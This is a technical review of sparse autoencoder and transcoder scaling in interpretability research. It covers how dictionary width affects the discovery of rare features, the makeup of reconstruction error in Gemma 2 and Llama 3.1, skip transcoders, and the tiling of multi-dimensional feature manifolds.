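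In all four categories, the chance that a dictionary had a feature for a concept rose with the concept's frequency, along an S-shaped curve. The wider the dictionary, the rarer the concepts it covered. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature was always slightly below one divided by the number of live features:

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{live}}$$

The threshold is roughly one mention per million tokens for the narrowest dictionary, one per 2.7 million for the middle one and one per 12 million for the widest. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live features, the three curves almost overlapped. They concluded that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

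If the rule holds beyond these widths, dead features made the largest dictionary's threshold about three times higher. With all 34 million features alive, the threshold would have been about one mention in 34 million tokens. Even so, many of the concepts Sonnet has learned are probably far rarer.

The rule is tentative because it rests on only three dictionaries and on concepts with simple names. Nobody can count mentions of an idea like deception by searching for a word. The test may miss a feature that is active but not among the five most active. The widest dictionary presumably also trained on more text than the others, so the results don't separate the effect of more features from that of more data.

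Sonnet and its SAEs had learned from similar text, so it was also unclear whether the dictionaries missed rare concepts because the SAEs had seen too few examples or because Sonnet itself may have represented them only weakly. A later experiment in the September issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests that the SAE's training data matters a good deal. Researchers had found few features specific to biological weapons in Sonnet, even with the 34-million-feature dictionary. When they added synthetic text about biological weapons to the SAE's training data, more specific features appeared, including one for modifying pathogens. The underlying model was the same, so Sonnet must already have represented these concepts. The note gives examples but no count of the new features, so the size of the effect is unknown.

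### Why each further slice costs more

A rare concept is hard to learn partly because training adjusts a feature's output direction only on tokens where the feature is active. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that for an isolated feature active on a share $\rho$ of tokens, the average update is proportional to $\rho$. Under ordinary training, a concept a thousand times rarer therefore gets average updates a thousand times smaller for the same error. The paper proposes a training rule that divides out $\rho$.

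The other part of the problem is the number of rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues speculate that their threshold reflects Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common item appears about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. The millionth most common concept would then be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth.

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a model represents 100 million concepts, and the concept at rank $r$ appears $0.1/r$ times per token, so the most common one appears once every 10 tokens. Suppose also that a dictionary with $N$ live features covers exactly the concepts that appear at least once per $N$ tokens, and that a concept must occur 1,000 times in the training data for the dictionary to learn it.

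| Live features | Concepts covered | Share of all concepts | Share of all mentions | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100,000 | 0.1% | 64% | 1 billion |
| 10 million | 1 million | 1% | 76% | 10 billion |
| 100 million | 10 million | 10% | 88% | 100 billion |
| 1 billion | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 1 trillion |

Each row has ten times as many features as the one above and needs ten times as many tokens, so it takes a hundred times the compute. It covers another 12% of mentions. The first million features cover 64% because they represent the most common concepts.

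Templeton and colleagues assumed that tokens must grow in proportion to features, reasoning that an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept. OpenAI's slower rate for GPT-4, about $n^{0.65}$, describes only how many tokens it takes for the average error to stop improving. Rare features have little effect on the average error, so it could level off before the dictionary has learned them.

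Widening a real dictionary also splits existing features, so not all the added features cover missing concepts. The 1-million-feature dictionary had a San Francisco feature that corresponded to two features at 4 million and eleven at 34 million, each for something more specific. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes such features as finer versions of existing ones that carry similar information and mostly lower the sparsity penalty. Other features were new, such as a group of earthquake features in the two wider Sonnet dictionaries that had no counterpart in the narrowest one. A dictionary that splits more of its existing features needs more width to cover the concepts it lacks.

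### How much is missing

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet's middle layer contains, and weren't sure that a full set was the right idea. They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". They wrote that finding all the features in every layer with their current methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had. They called this untenable and asked for far more efficient algorithms. Among other approaches, they suggested a mixture of experts, which runs only part of a network on each input and could reduce the compute needed for extra features.

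Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, took the argument further in "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a short note in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The largest dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knew about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about which streets cross. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Claude also knew who Olah was, but the dictionary was far from having a feature for him. There might also be large numbers of features for memorised text, which would hardly ever activate.

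Rare features could then be the vast majority of all features, and without a breakthrough, those below some frequency might be impossible to find. Olah compared them to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but whose influence they can observe. He left open whether much more efficient dictionary learning could find them. Ameisen and colleagues use "dark matter" more broadly, for reconstruction error whether or not rare features cause it.

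In 2024 the aim was still a complete account of the model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift from decomposing whole models towards research that can help safety work within 6 to 18 months.

### What a missing concept costs

Olah's argument depends on each concept in the model having its own feature, which may not be the case. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and one for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The model might likewise represent a particular coffee shop by combining features for cafés, a neighbourhood and a name. The dictionary could then reconstruct the activation fairly well without a feature for that shop, and counting missing concepts would overstate the reconstruction error.

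Even when a feature is truly missing, it may add little to the error. If features are nearly perpendicular, leaving one out adds about $p\,a^2$ to the average squared error, where $p$ is the share of tokens on which it is active and $a$ is its typical strength. At equal strength, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens adds a thousandth as much error as one that appears once in a million. In the illustration above, the dictionary with 10 million live features lacks 99% of the concepts, but those concepts account for only 24% of the mentions. Olah also acknowledged that rarity makes features less important.

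This is a good reason not to judge a replacement model by how many concepts it lacks. But 24% is still a lot, because under Zipf's law the rare concepts are numerous enough to add up. An average over ordinary text is also a poor guide to prompts on a rare subject, such as biological weapons, where the missing feature may be the one that matters most. Adding more text about the subject to the training data helps, but only when researchers know in advance what they are looking for.

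A dictionary can have low reconstruction error without having found the right features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must also work on its own, recovered the known features best despite relatively poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations better without learning the true features.

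Another option is to weight the error by its effect on the model's output. The April 2024 notes propose adding a term to the SAE's training loss:

$$\beta\,\left|(\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L_{LM}\right|$$

Here $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction error, and the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} L_{LM}$ measures how small changes in the activation affect the language model's prediction loss. The term is large when the missing part would change the model's predictions and close to zero otherwise. Templeton and colleagues hoped this use of gradients might also let SAEs learn rare features from less data. In a brief trial on a one-layer model, the resulting features looked about as good as the usual ones, but the researchers did not consider this conclusive.

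## Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1: what the unexplained error consists of

Checking a dictionary for elements and cities, as Anthropic did on Sonnet, reveals only the gaps that someone thought to look for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the reconstruction errors themselves, on open models with public SAEs. They found that a linear function of the original activation can predict much of an SAE's error. Wider SAEs had less of this predictable error, but the rest stayed about the same size, at least in the two middle layers with the most SAEs to compare. If that pattern continues, widening a dictionary will eventually do very little to reduce the error, and reducing it further will take a different kind of improvement.

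### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google's set of SAEs for Gemma 2, and Llama Scope, a similar set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Scope has only one L0 and two widths per layer, so the results on width come from Gemma 2, mainly from layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

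For an activation $\mathbf{x}$, the error is $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \text{Sae}(\mathbf{x})$. One regression predicts its squared length and the other predicts the whole vector:

$$\lVert \mathbf{e} \rVert^2 \approx \mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{e} \approx B\mathbf{x}$$

Both also include a constant term. The score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the prediction explains on the test activations.

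The first regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. The activation's length and the language model's loss were much worse predictors. So was the token's identity, except in the first few layers. The second regression explained 15% to 72% of the error vector, and this share fell as the SAEs got wider or had more active features. These percentages are averages over the vector's entries, and Shi and colleagues point out that such an average can differ from the share of the total error explained.

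Engels and colleagues found that the linearly predictable part of the error is more than a scaled-down copy of the activation. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, so part of the error is such a copy, which a linear map predicts trivially. If the regression had predicted only that part, the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation would have been near 1, but it was around 0.5.

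They think the predictable part is largely ordinary features that the SAE has not learned. Suppose the error is a sum of missing features with perpendicular directions $\mathbf{y}_i$ and strengths $w_i$. Its squared length is $\sum_i w_i^2$, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the strengths, $\sum_i b_i w_i$. If each feature is either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$, setting $b_i = s_i$ makes the two sums equal. Real features vary in strength and overlap a little, so the prediction should be good but imperfect.

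### What extra width removes

To measure what the linear map can't recover, Engels and colleagues add its prediction to the SAE's reconstruction and calculate how much of the activation's variance is still missing:

$$\text{FVU}_{nonlinear} = 1 - R^2\big(\mathbf{x},\ \text{Sae}(\mathbf{x}) + B\mathbf{x}\big)$$

They measure error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and call the part that isn't linearly predictable the nonlinear error. In the two middle layers, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAE width grew at a fixed L0. Total error fell, so the improvement came from the linearly predictable part. They attribute it to features that the narrower SAEs lacked. They therefore divide the total error into absent features, which wider SAEs pick up, linear error that would remain at any width, and nonlinear error.

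For layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, at an L0 of about 60, Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the total as

$$L(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the width of the dictionary. (The constant is close to the 0.19 that OpenAI's formula gives for GPT-4 at the same sparsity, which may be a coincidence.) At 16,384 features the linear and nonlinear parts were about equal, so each was about 0.16. Together with the assumption that the nonlinear part stays flat, this gives a rough breakdown:

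| Width (one layer) | Total error | Absent features | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Unlimited | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

Halving the error from features missing from the dictionary takes a dictionary about nine times as wide. At a million features, the missing features account for about a seventh of the error, and further widening could lower the total error by at most three more percentage points.

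The last row is an extrapolation. The SAEs had between about 16,000 and a million features, and both the constant and the flat line extend trends from that range. The remaining linear error is the least certain figure because it is a small difference between two extrapolated numbers. The flat line also doesn't clearly hold at other layers. Nonlinear error fell somewhat with width at layers 5 and 19 of the smaller model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one, though there were too few SAEs at those layers to be sure. Letting more features be active also reduced nonlinear error at every layer examined.

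Wide SAEs also have large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones. For pairs of layer-20 SAEs with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues predicted the wider SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the narrower one's by a single constant. This worked well, though less well as the difference in width grew. When they split the error on a sample of 100 tokens into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank with width on individual tokens, while the nonlinear part mostly stayed the same.

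If transcoders behave the same way, researchers doing circuit tracing could save compute by using a small dictionary to find the prompts on which a large one would also have large errors. But the result is for ordinary text. If a wide dictionary has a feature for a rare concept that the small one lacks, its error on that concept's few tokens might be much lower, with little effect on the overall correlation.

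### Testing the split

By definition, the two parts differ in whether a linear map can predict them. Whether they also differ in content is a separate matter. Engels and colleagues propose that the error of an SAE with $m$ features has three sources:

$$\mathbf{e} = \sum_{i>m} w_i\,\mathbf{y}_i + \text{Dense}(\mathbf{x}) + \text{Introduced}(\mathbf{x})$$

The sum contains the features that the SAE hasn't learned. The dense term contains whatever doesn't fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace, such as random noise or features that the model doesn't store as directions. The last term is error that the SAE introduces, for example by getting the direction or strength of a learned feature slightly wrong. They suspect that the linear map mostly recovers the first two terms, and that the nonlinear error therefore comes mostly from the SAE. If so, a better dictionary design could remove it.

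They first applied the length regression to each part separately, across 329 SAEs. The nonlinear part's length was notably harder to predict, which suggests that this part contains fewer unlearned features. However, the difference follows partly from how the linear part is defined. The linear part is $B\mathbf{x}$, so it is a sum of the activation's own features after a linear map, and the activation's length is almost perfectly predictable.

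For the second test, they trained new SAEs on each part of the error from a single layer-20 SAE with about 16,000 features. The SAE trained on the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. A language model also scored features from the linear part as about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small. If the linear part were mostly ordinary features that the original dictionary was too small to include, one might also expect a new SAE to explain more than 46% of its variance, unless those features are too rare to learn easily.

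In the third test, Engels and colleagues ran the language model on SAE reconstructions with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, though the linear part may have restored slightly more. Nonlinear error therefore affects the model's performance, and researchers can't ignore it.

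They also tested the method on artificial activations. They used an SAE's reconstructions as the activations, so that every feature was known, then hid some features and added noise. The method's estimate of dense error had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and its estimate of introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise they added to the SAE's output.

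A second set of artificial activations, built from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space, gave a worse result. Even with no noise, the linear correction left some variance unexplained. This amount should have been zero throughout, but it rose and then fell as more features were hidden.

Superposition is a likely reason. When there are far more features than dimensions, a linear map can't separate the missing features from the ones that overlap with them, so some of the missing features end up in the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues accept that their method may give only an upper limit on introduced error. The flat trend in the middle layers is some evidence against a large contribution from missing features, since nonlinear error should otherwise fall as wider SAEs learn them. But a curve that rises and then falls is also nearly flat around its peak, so a 64-fold range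 of widths isn't enough to rule out a large contribution. Random directions imitate real activations poorly, and the more realistic test did work, but it still seems safer to treat "nonlinear" as describing what a linear map misses than as proof of where the error comes from.

### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear part

The SAE may introduce some of the error itself because its encoder has to choose the active features in a single step. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that builds up each reconstruction by choosing features one after another. With the same number of active features, total error fell by 3% to 5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. They suggest that gradient pursuit fixes easy linear mistakes such as shrinkage. Poor feature choices by the encoder therefore explain little of the nonlinear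 error, although the dictionary's directions could still cause it.

In the other attempt, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 from other parts of the model. They took SAE reconstructions of the previous layer's residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs added to it, and fitted a linear map from each one to the error. Individually, these reconstructions predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error. Layer 20's own SAE reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but the researchers warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction.

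The figures for earlier components are small, but they matter for attribution graphs, where error nodes have no incoming edges. With a linear map from earlier features, a researcher could trace perhaps a tenth of an error node back to something readable.

Training on a narrower range of text reduces the linear part. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 on about 195,000 medical questions and answers. At every L0, these SAEs explained 15% to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's. They then repeated the split into linear and nonlinear error on the 9-billion-parameter model. The remaining error was smaller, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. One would expect this if the linear part consists of features that a general dictionary had no room for. The medical text was also easier to reconstruct, since exam questions in a uniform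 format vary much less than general text. The method reduces error in one subject, and the nonlinear part remains the main obstacle there too.

### Whether the error matters to the model

In 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. Shrinkage didn't explain the gap, which also appeared when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token. If SAEs systematically miss what the model most relies on, reconstruction error understates how much they harm its predictions.

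The comparison depends a lot on how the random steps are chosen. Activations vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a step in a uniformly random direction is mostly along directions with little variation. Stefan Heimersheim, in a July 2024 interim report written with input from Jake Mendel, found that such steps had much less effect than random steps with the same statistical spread across directions as real activations.

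*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) then reran Gurnee's comparison with a better baseline. The July experiment had moved each activation towards another one, which also subtracts some of the original activation, and that subtraction has a large effect of its own. (Heimersheim has since expressed less confidence in the July report's claim that directions towards real activations are especially sensitive.) The new baseline was the difference between two random vectors with realistic spread, neither involving the original activation. Against this baseline, SAE errors no longer looked unusually harmful. The effects were nearly the same at layer 6, but the comparison varied considerably from layer to layer. Engels and colleagues describe Gurnee's effect as having disappeared, which is a little stronger than these results support.

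SAE errors are thus about as harmful as realistic disturbances of the same size, which still change the model's predictions. This fits the Gemma 2 finding that both parts of the error raise the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

Some of the increase in loss may arise because the later layers were not trained on reconstructions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fine-tunes only the layers after the SAE, using small add-on matrices and 15 million tokens of text. This closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE and the original. The adapted layers still receive only the reconstruction, so much of the gap can't come from information that is unrecoverable from it. But fine-tuning changes the model, which makes it a doubtful remedy for someone trying to explain the original.

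Changing the SAE avoids that problem. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that fully fine-tuning the SAE worked best, but a rank-2 correction, which can adjust a weight matrix in only two independent ways, gave more than half of the improvement. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the error has a simple, easily corrected cause.

Averages over all errors can also hide large differences between directions. In one of several examples that Shi and colleagues review, the direction with the most variance had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An ordinary SAE still used 593 features to represent it, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. In a 2026 experiment by Gurnee and others, a component with only 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector accounted for most of the vector's effect. Swapping that component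 for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%. The experiment did not test whether SAE reconstructions preserve the small component. If they don't, an SAE could have low reconstruction error and still give a badly incomplete explanation.

Shi and colleagues cite work by Samuel Marks and others in which removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted a circuit's behaviour. A circuit made only of readable features would have failed at the task it was supposed to explain.

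### Transcoders

Replacement models use transcoders, and the split above describes SAEs on the residual stream. The closest follow-up is Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, which introduced the skip transcoder:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + W_{skip}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction plus a linear prediction of its error, except that training fits both parts together. The features no longer have to reproduce what a linear map can compute.

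Paulo and colleagues replaced MLP outputs with the reconstructions and measured the increase in the language model's loss:

| Model | Width (one layer) | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
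| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder did best every time, and its features were at least as interpretable as the ordinary transcoder's. Its advantage ranged from about an eighth on Pythia 410M to two-thirds on Gemma 2 2B. Oddly, the ordinary transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests that small differences in the table mean little. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) adopts skip transcoders partly because ordinary transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs.

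The skip connection is linear, so a researcher can trace influence through it, but it has no separate features to interpret. It moves some of what would have been in an error node into a dense matrix without explaining it. This may be part of why skip transcoders lowered reconstruction error in GPT-2 without improving the replacement score.

Paulo and colleagues cite the work on dark matter but do not split their own errors into linear and nonlinear parts. The split would also mean something different for a transcoder. The features an SAE misses are present in its input, so a linear map from that input may recover them. A transcoder has to predict what the MLP computes from the input, usually nonlinearly, so a linear map from the input would recover less of what it misses. Much of a transcoder's "nonlinear" error could be features that a wider transcoder would learn, so the flat line from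 Gemma 2's residual stream is weak evidence that transcoder error stops falling at the same point.

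## Multi-dimensional features: when added width finds nothing new

A wider SAE can reduce error by adding features for rare concepts that narrower ones missed, but it can also do so by adding more features for concepts they already covered. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) works out when features of the second kind would take up most of the added width. In one of the paper's simulations, a dictionary with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

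### Concepts with more than one dimension

The days of the week are the standard example. In Mistral-7B, an open model, the activations for the seven days form a ring in calendar order, and so do those for the months. When Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, moved activations around these rings, the model's calendar predictions changed. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for continuous quantities such as temperature and age. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. (They usually call a dictionary's learned units latents, because "feature" could otherwise mean either the unit or the thing in the model that it represents.)

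A dictionary feature can only add a positive multiple of one direction. Four features can rebuild any point on a circle exactly, one each for up, down, left and right, but two of them usually have to be active at once. If the sparsity setting allows only one, the dictionary has to divide the circle into arcs and give each arc its own feature, which is called tiling. With $n$ evenly spaced features, the average error as a share of the squared radius is

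$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

The error is 18% with four features, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. It keeps falling even though the dictionary already covered the concept with four. Seven features could be enough to tile the days of the week, but temperature has no natural number of tiles.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. Suppose a concept spans $d$ dimensions and at most $k < d$ features can be active for it. To get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of every activation of length $t$, a dictionary needs at least

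$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

features, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. Once $k$ reaches $d$, a fixed set of $d$ directions is enough, or $2d$ if features can't be negative.

An L1 penalty encourages extra directions even then. Rebuilding a vector of length 1 that lies halfway between two perpendicular directions takes a total activation of 1.41 with two features along those directions, but only 1 with a single feature pointing straight at the vector. The proof of this second effect covers L1 dictionaries but not TopK ones.

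### How a dictionary divides its width

Michaud and colleagues adapted a 2024 model by Ari Brill of how neural networks divide their capacity among patterns in data. Concept $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and the dictionary's loss on it is $L_i(n_i)$ when it gets $n_i$ features. Training then amounts to choosing the split of $N$ features that minimises the total:

$$\min \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

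This assumes that each feature helps represent only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is quite true of real dictionaries.

If every concept needs exactly one feature, the best dictionary of $N$ features has one for each of the $N$ most common concepts. Each added feature then represents the next most common concept.

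For manifolds, they assume that the loss on each concept falls gradually, as $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$, and that frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best split, moving a feature from one concept to another gains nothing, so the marginal gain $\beta\,p_i\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be equal for all covered concepts. It follows that

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

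Let $D$ be the number of concepts covered. The rarest of them gets about one feature, so $n_i = (D/i)^{\gamma}$, and adding these up gives the width:

$$N = D^{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{D} i^{-\gamma}$$

When $\alpha < \beta$, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the sum grows as $D^{1-\gamma}$. The number of concepts covered, $D$, then grows in proportion to width, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. When $\beta < \alpha$, $\gamma$ is above 1 and the sum approaches a constant. $D$ then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, so the share of features that represent a new concept tends to zero, while the loss still falls as $N^{-\beta}$. In this bad regime, finer tiling of common manifolds lowers the loss more than covering rarer concepts does.

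The following allocations use $\alpha = 0.5$ and compare $\beta = 2$, the rate for the circle above, with $\beta = 0.2$. A dictionary with no features would have a loss of 1.

| β | Width | Features on the most common concept | Features on the ten most common | Concepts covered | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 23 | 114 | 516 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 1 million | 708 | 3,600 | 500,000 | 0.002 |
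| 0.2 | 1,000 | 301 | 715 | 96 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 1 million | 235,000 | 557,000 | 19,800 | 0.14 |

With $\beta = 2$, about half of the drop in loss comes from newly covered concepts. With $\beta = 0.2$, 88% of the drop comes from the 96 concepts that the narrow dictionary already covered, and nearly a quarter of the million features go to a single concept.

One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In the simulation with 100 million features, only the most common concept was a manifold, with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, and every other concept needed one feature. About 97 million features went to the manifold.

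### Which regime real dictionaries are in

To explore possible values of $\beta$, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds, including hollow spheres, whose points are all the same distance from the centre. On higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling as features were added, up to at least 10,000. In six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05. That slope can't continue for long. With their L1 coefficient of 0.1, no dictionary can get the loss on a unit sphere below 0.0975, and in seven dimensions a simple set of $2d$ features already brings it to about 0.2.

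When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, extra features stopped helping the SAEs at about $2d$. The same happened with JumpReLU and the tanh penalty that Anthropic uses for its transcoders, probably because these features switch on above a threshold. A vector of length 2 pointing 60 degrees away from a feature's direction passes the same threshold as a vector of length 1 pointing along it, so a feature can't respond to just one narrow arc at every length. Real concepts also vary in strength, and Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument that manifolds are harmless.

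The argument is weaker for very sparse dictionaries. On artificial activations, Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many TopK features accounted for 90% of what the dictionary contributed to each concept. For a 16-dimensional concept, the count was 31.8 (almost exactly $2d$) with 64 active features per token, but 646.8 with 32 active, where reconstruction was also worse. For four-dimensional concepts, it was about eight at both settings. A low L0 can therefore bring back tiling for concepts with many dimensions.

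Too little sparsity pressure can also cause splitting. In a toy network with a known set of features, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that as the dictionary widened, the number of features levelled off when the L1 coefficient was at least 0.1 but kept growing when it was 0.01.

The value of $\alpha$ is even harder to estimate. Michaud and colleagues sorted the features of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and inferred an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so those slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and put the dictionaries in the good regime. The measurement is poor evidence either way, because tiling replaces one frequently active feature with many rarer ones and so changes the slope. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses exponents from language model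 scaling laws and gives 0.07 to 0.34. That whole range is above 0.05, so dictionaries would be in the bad regime if hollow spheres were typical.

Anthropic's test on Claude 3 Sonnet doesn't settle the matter either. In the theoretical model, the frequency of the rarest covered concept falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the good regime and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the bad one. On Sonnet, it fell roughly as one over the number of live features. This is consistent with either regime, because $\alpha$ would be close to zero under Zipf's law and $\beta$ would be close to zero if gains from tiling were slow.

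If thousands of features tiled one low-dimensional manifold, many should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such features in Gemma Scope SAEs and found few. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 features with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one SAE they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. This makes extreme tiling of a simple shape less likely, but the check could miss moderate tiling, because 24 evenly spaced directions on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.966 to their neighbours, below that threshold.

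Bhalla and colleagues looked for tiling more directly. They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, at 8 and 16 times the width of the activation vector, and kept the SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance. For each known manifold, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how well the set reconstructed the manifold. Reconstruction levelled off only after they had added many more features than the manifold had dimensions. On the manifold for years, some features fired only for years with a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

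Tiling therefore happens in real dictionaries, even ones with low error. But the regime depends on how the number of tiles grows with width, and comparing two widths a factor of two apart gives little evidence about that growth. A hundred features on one manifold would hardly matter in a dictionary of 65,536 features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a related pattern across hundreds of SAEs, in which the features that contributed most to the activations were more redundant and less interpretable than the rest.

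### Sorting the features of a wider dictionary

Another approach is to compare a narrow dictionary with a wider one, feature by feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) does this with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, from 768 to 98,304 features wide. Its method, called stitching, adds features from the wider SAE to the narrower one and measures the change in error. A feature that lowers the error carries information the narrow SAE lacked, while one that raises it duplicates information the narrow SAE already had.

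They found that the direction of a feature predicts the result fairly well, so they counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the narrow SAE was at most 0.7. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* gives the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 features:

| Features in the wider SAE | Number | Lower the error when added | Raise the error when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 657 | 628 | 29 |
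| Similar to an old feature | 879 | 281 | 598 |

One new feature responded to "make sure", and no feature in the narrow SAE was similar to it. Adding all 657 new features cut the error by almost 10%, a little over half of the 18% gap between the two SAEs. Leask and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features, using a lower threshold of 0.4.

By these counts, 43% of the wider SAE's features are new, but at this very small scale, most of the *added* width seems to have gone to new information. The wider SAE has 768 extra features. If each old feature kept one counterpart, 111 of the extra features are finer versions of old ones and the other 657 are new. About 90 of the new ones may be noise, since 6% of features have no match even between two SAEs of the same width.

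This result may not extend to large dictionaries, for two reasons. First, a layer of GPT-2 surely has far more than 1,536 common concepts, so many were still left to find. Second, "new" here means a new direction, which need not be a new concept. Directions 45 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so a feature for an uncovered stretch of a known circle could count as new and lower the error. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity between directions failed to group the features belonging to one manifold, but statistics on which features fire together did much better.

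Splitting is easy to see over a larger range of widths. The 768-feature SAE had one feature for weekdays in general, while the 49,152-feature SAE had separate features for individual days and some that covered several days.

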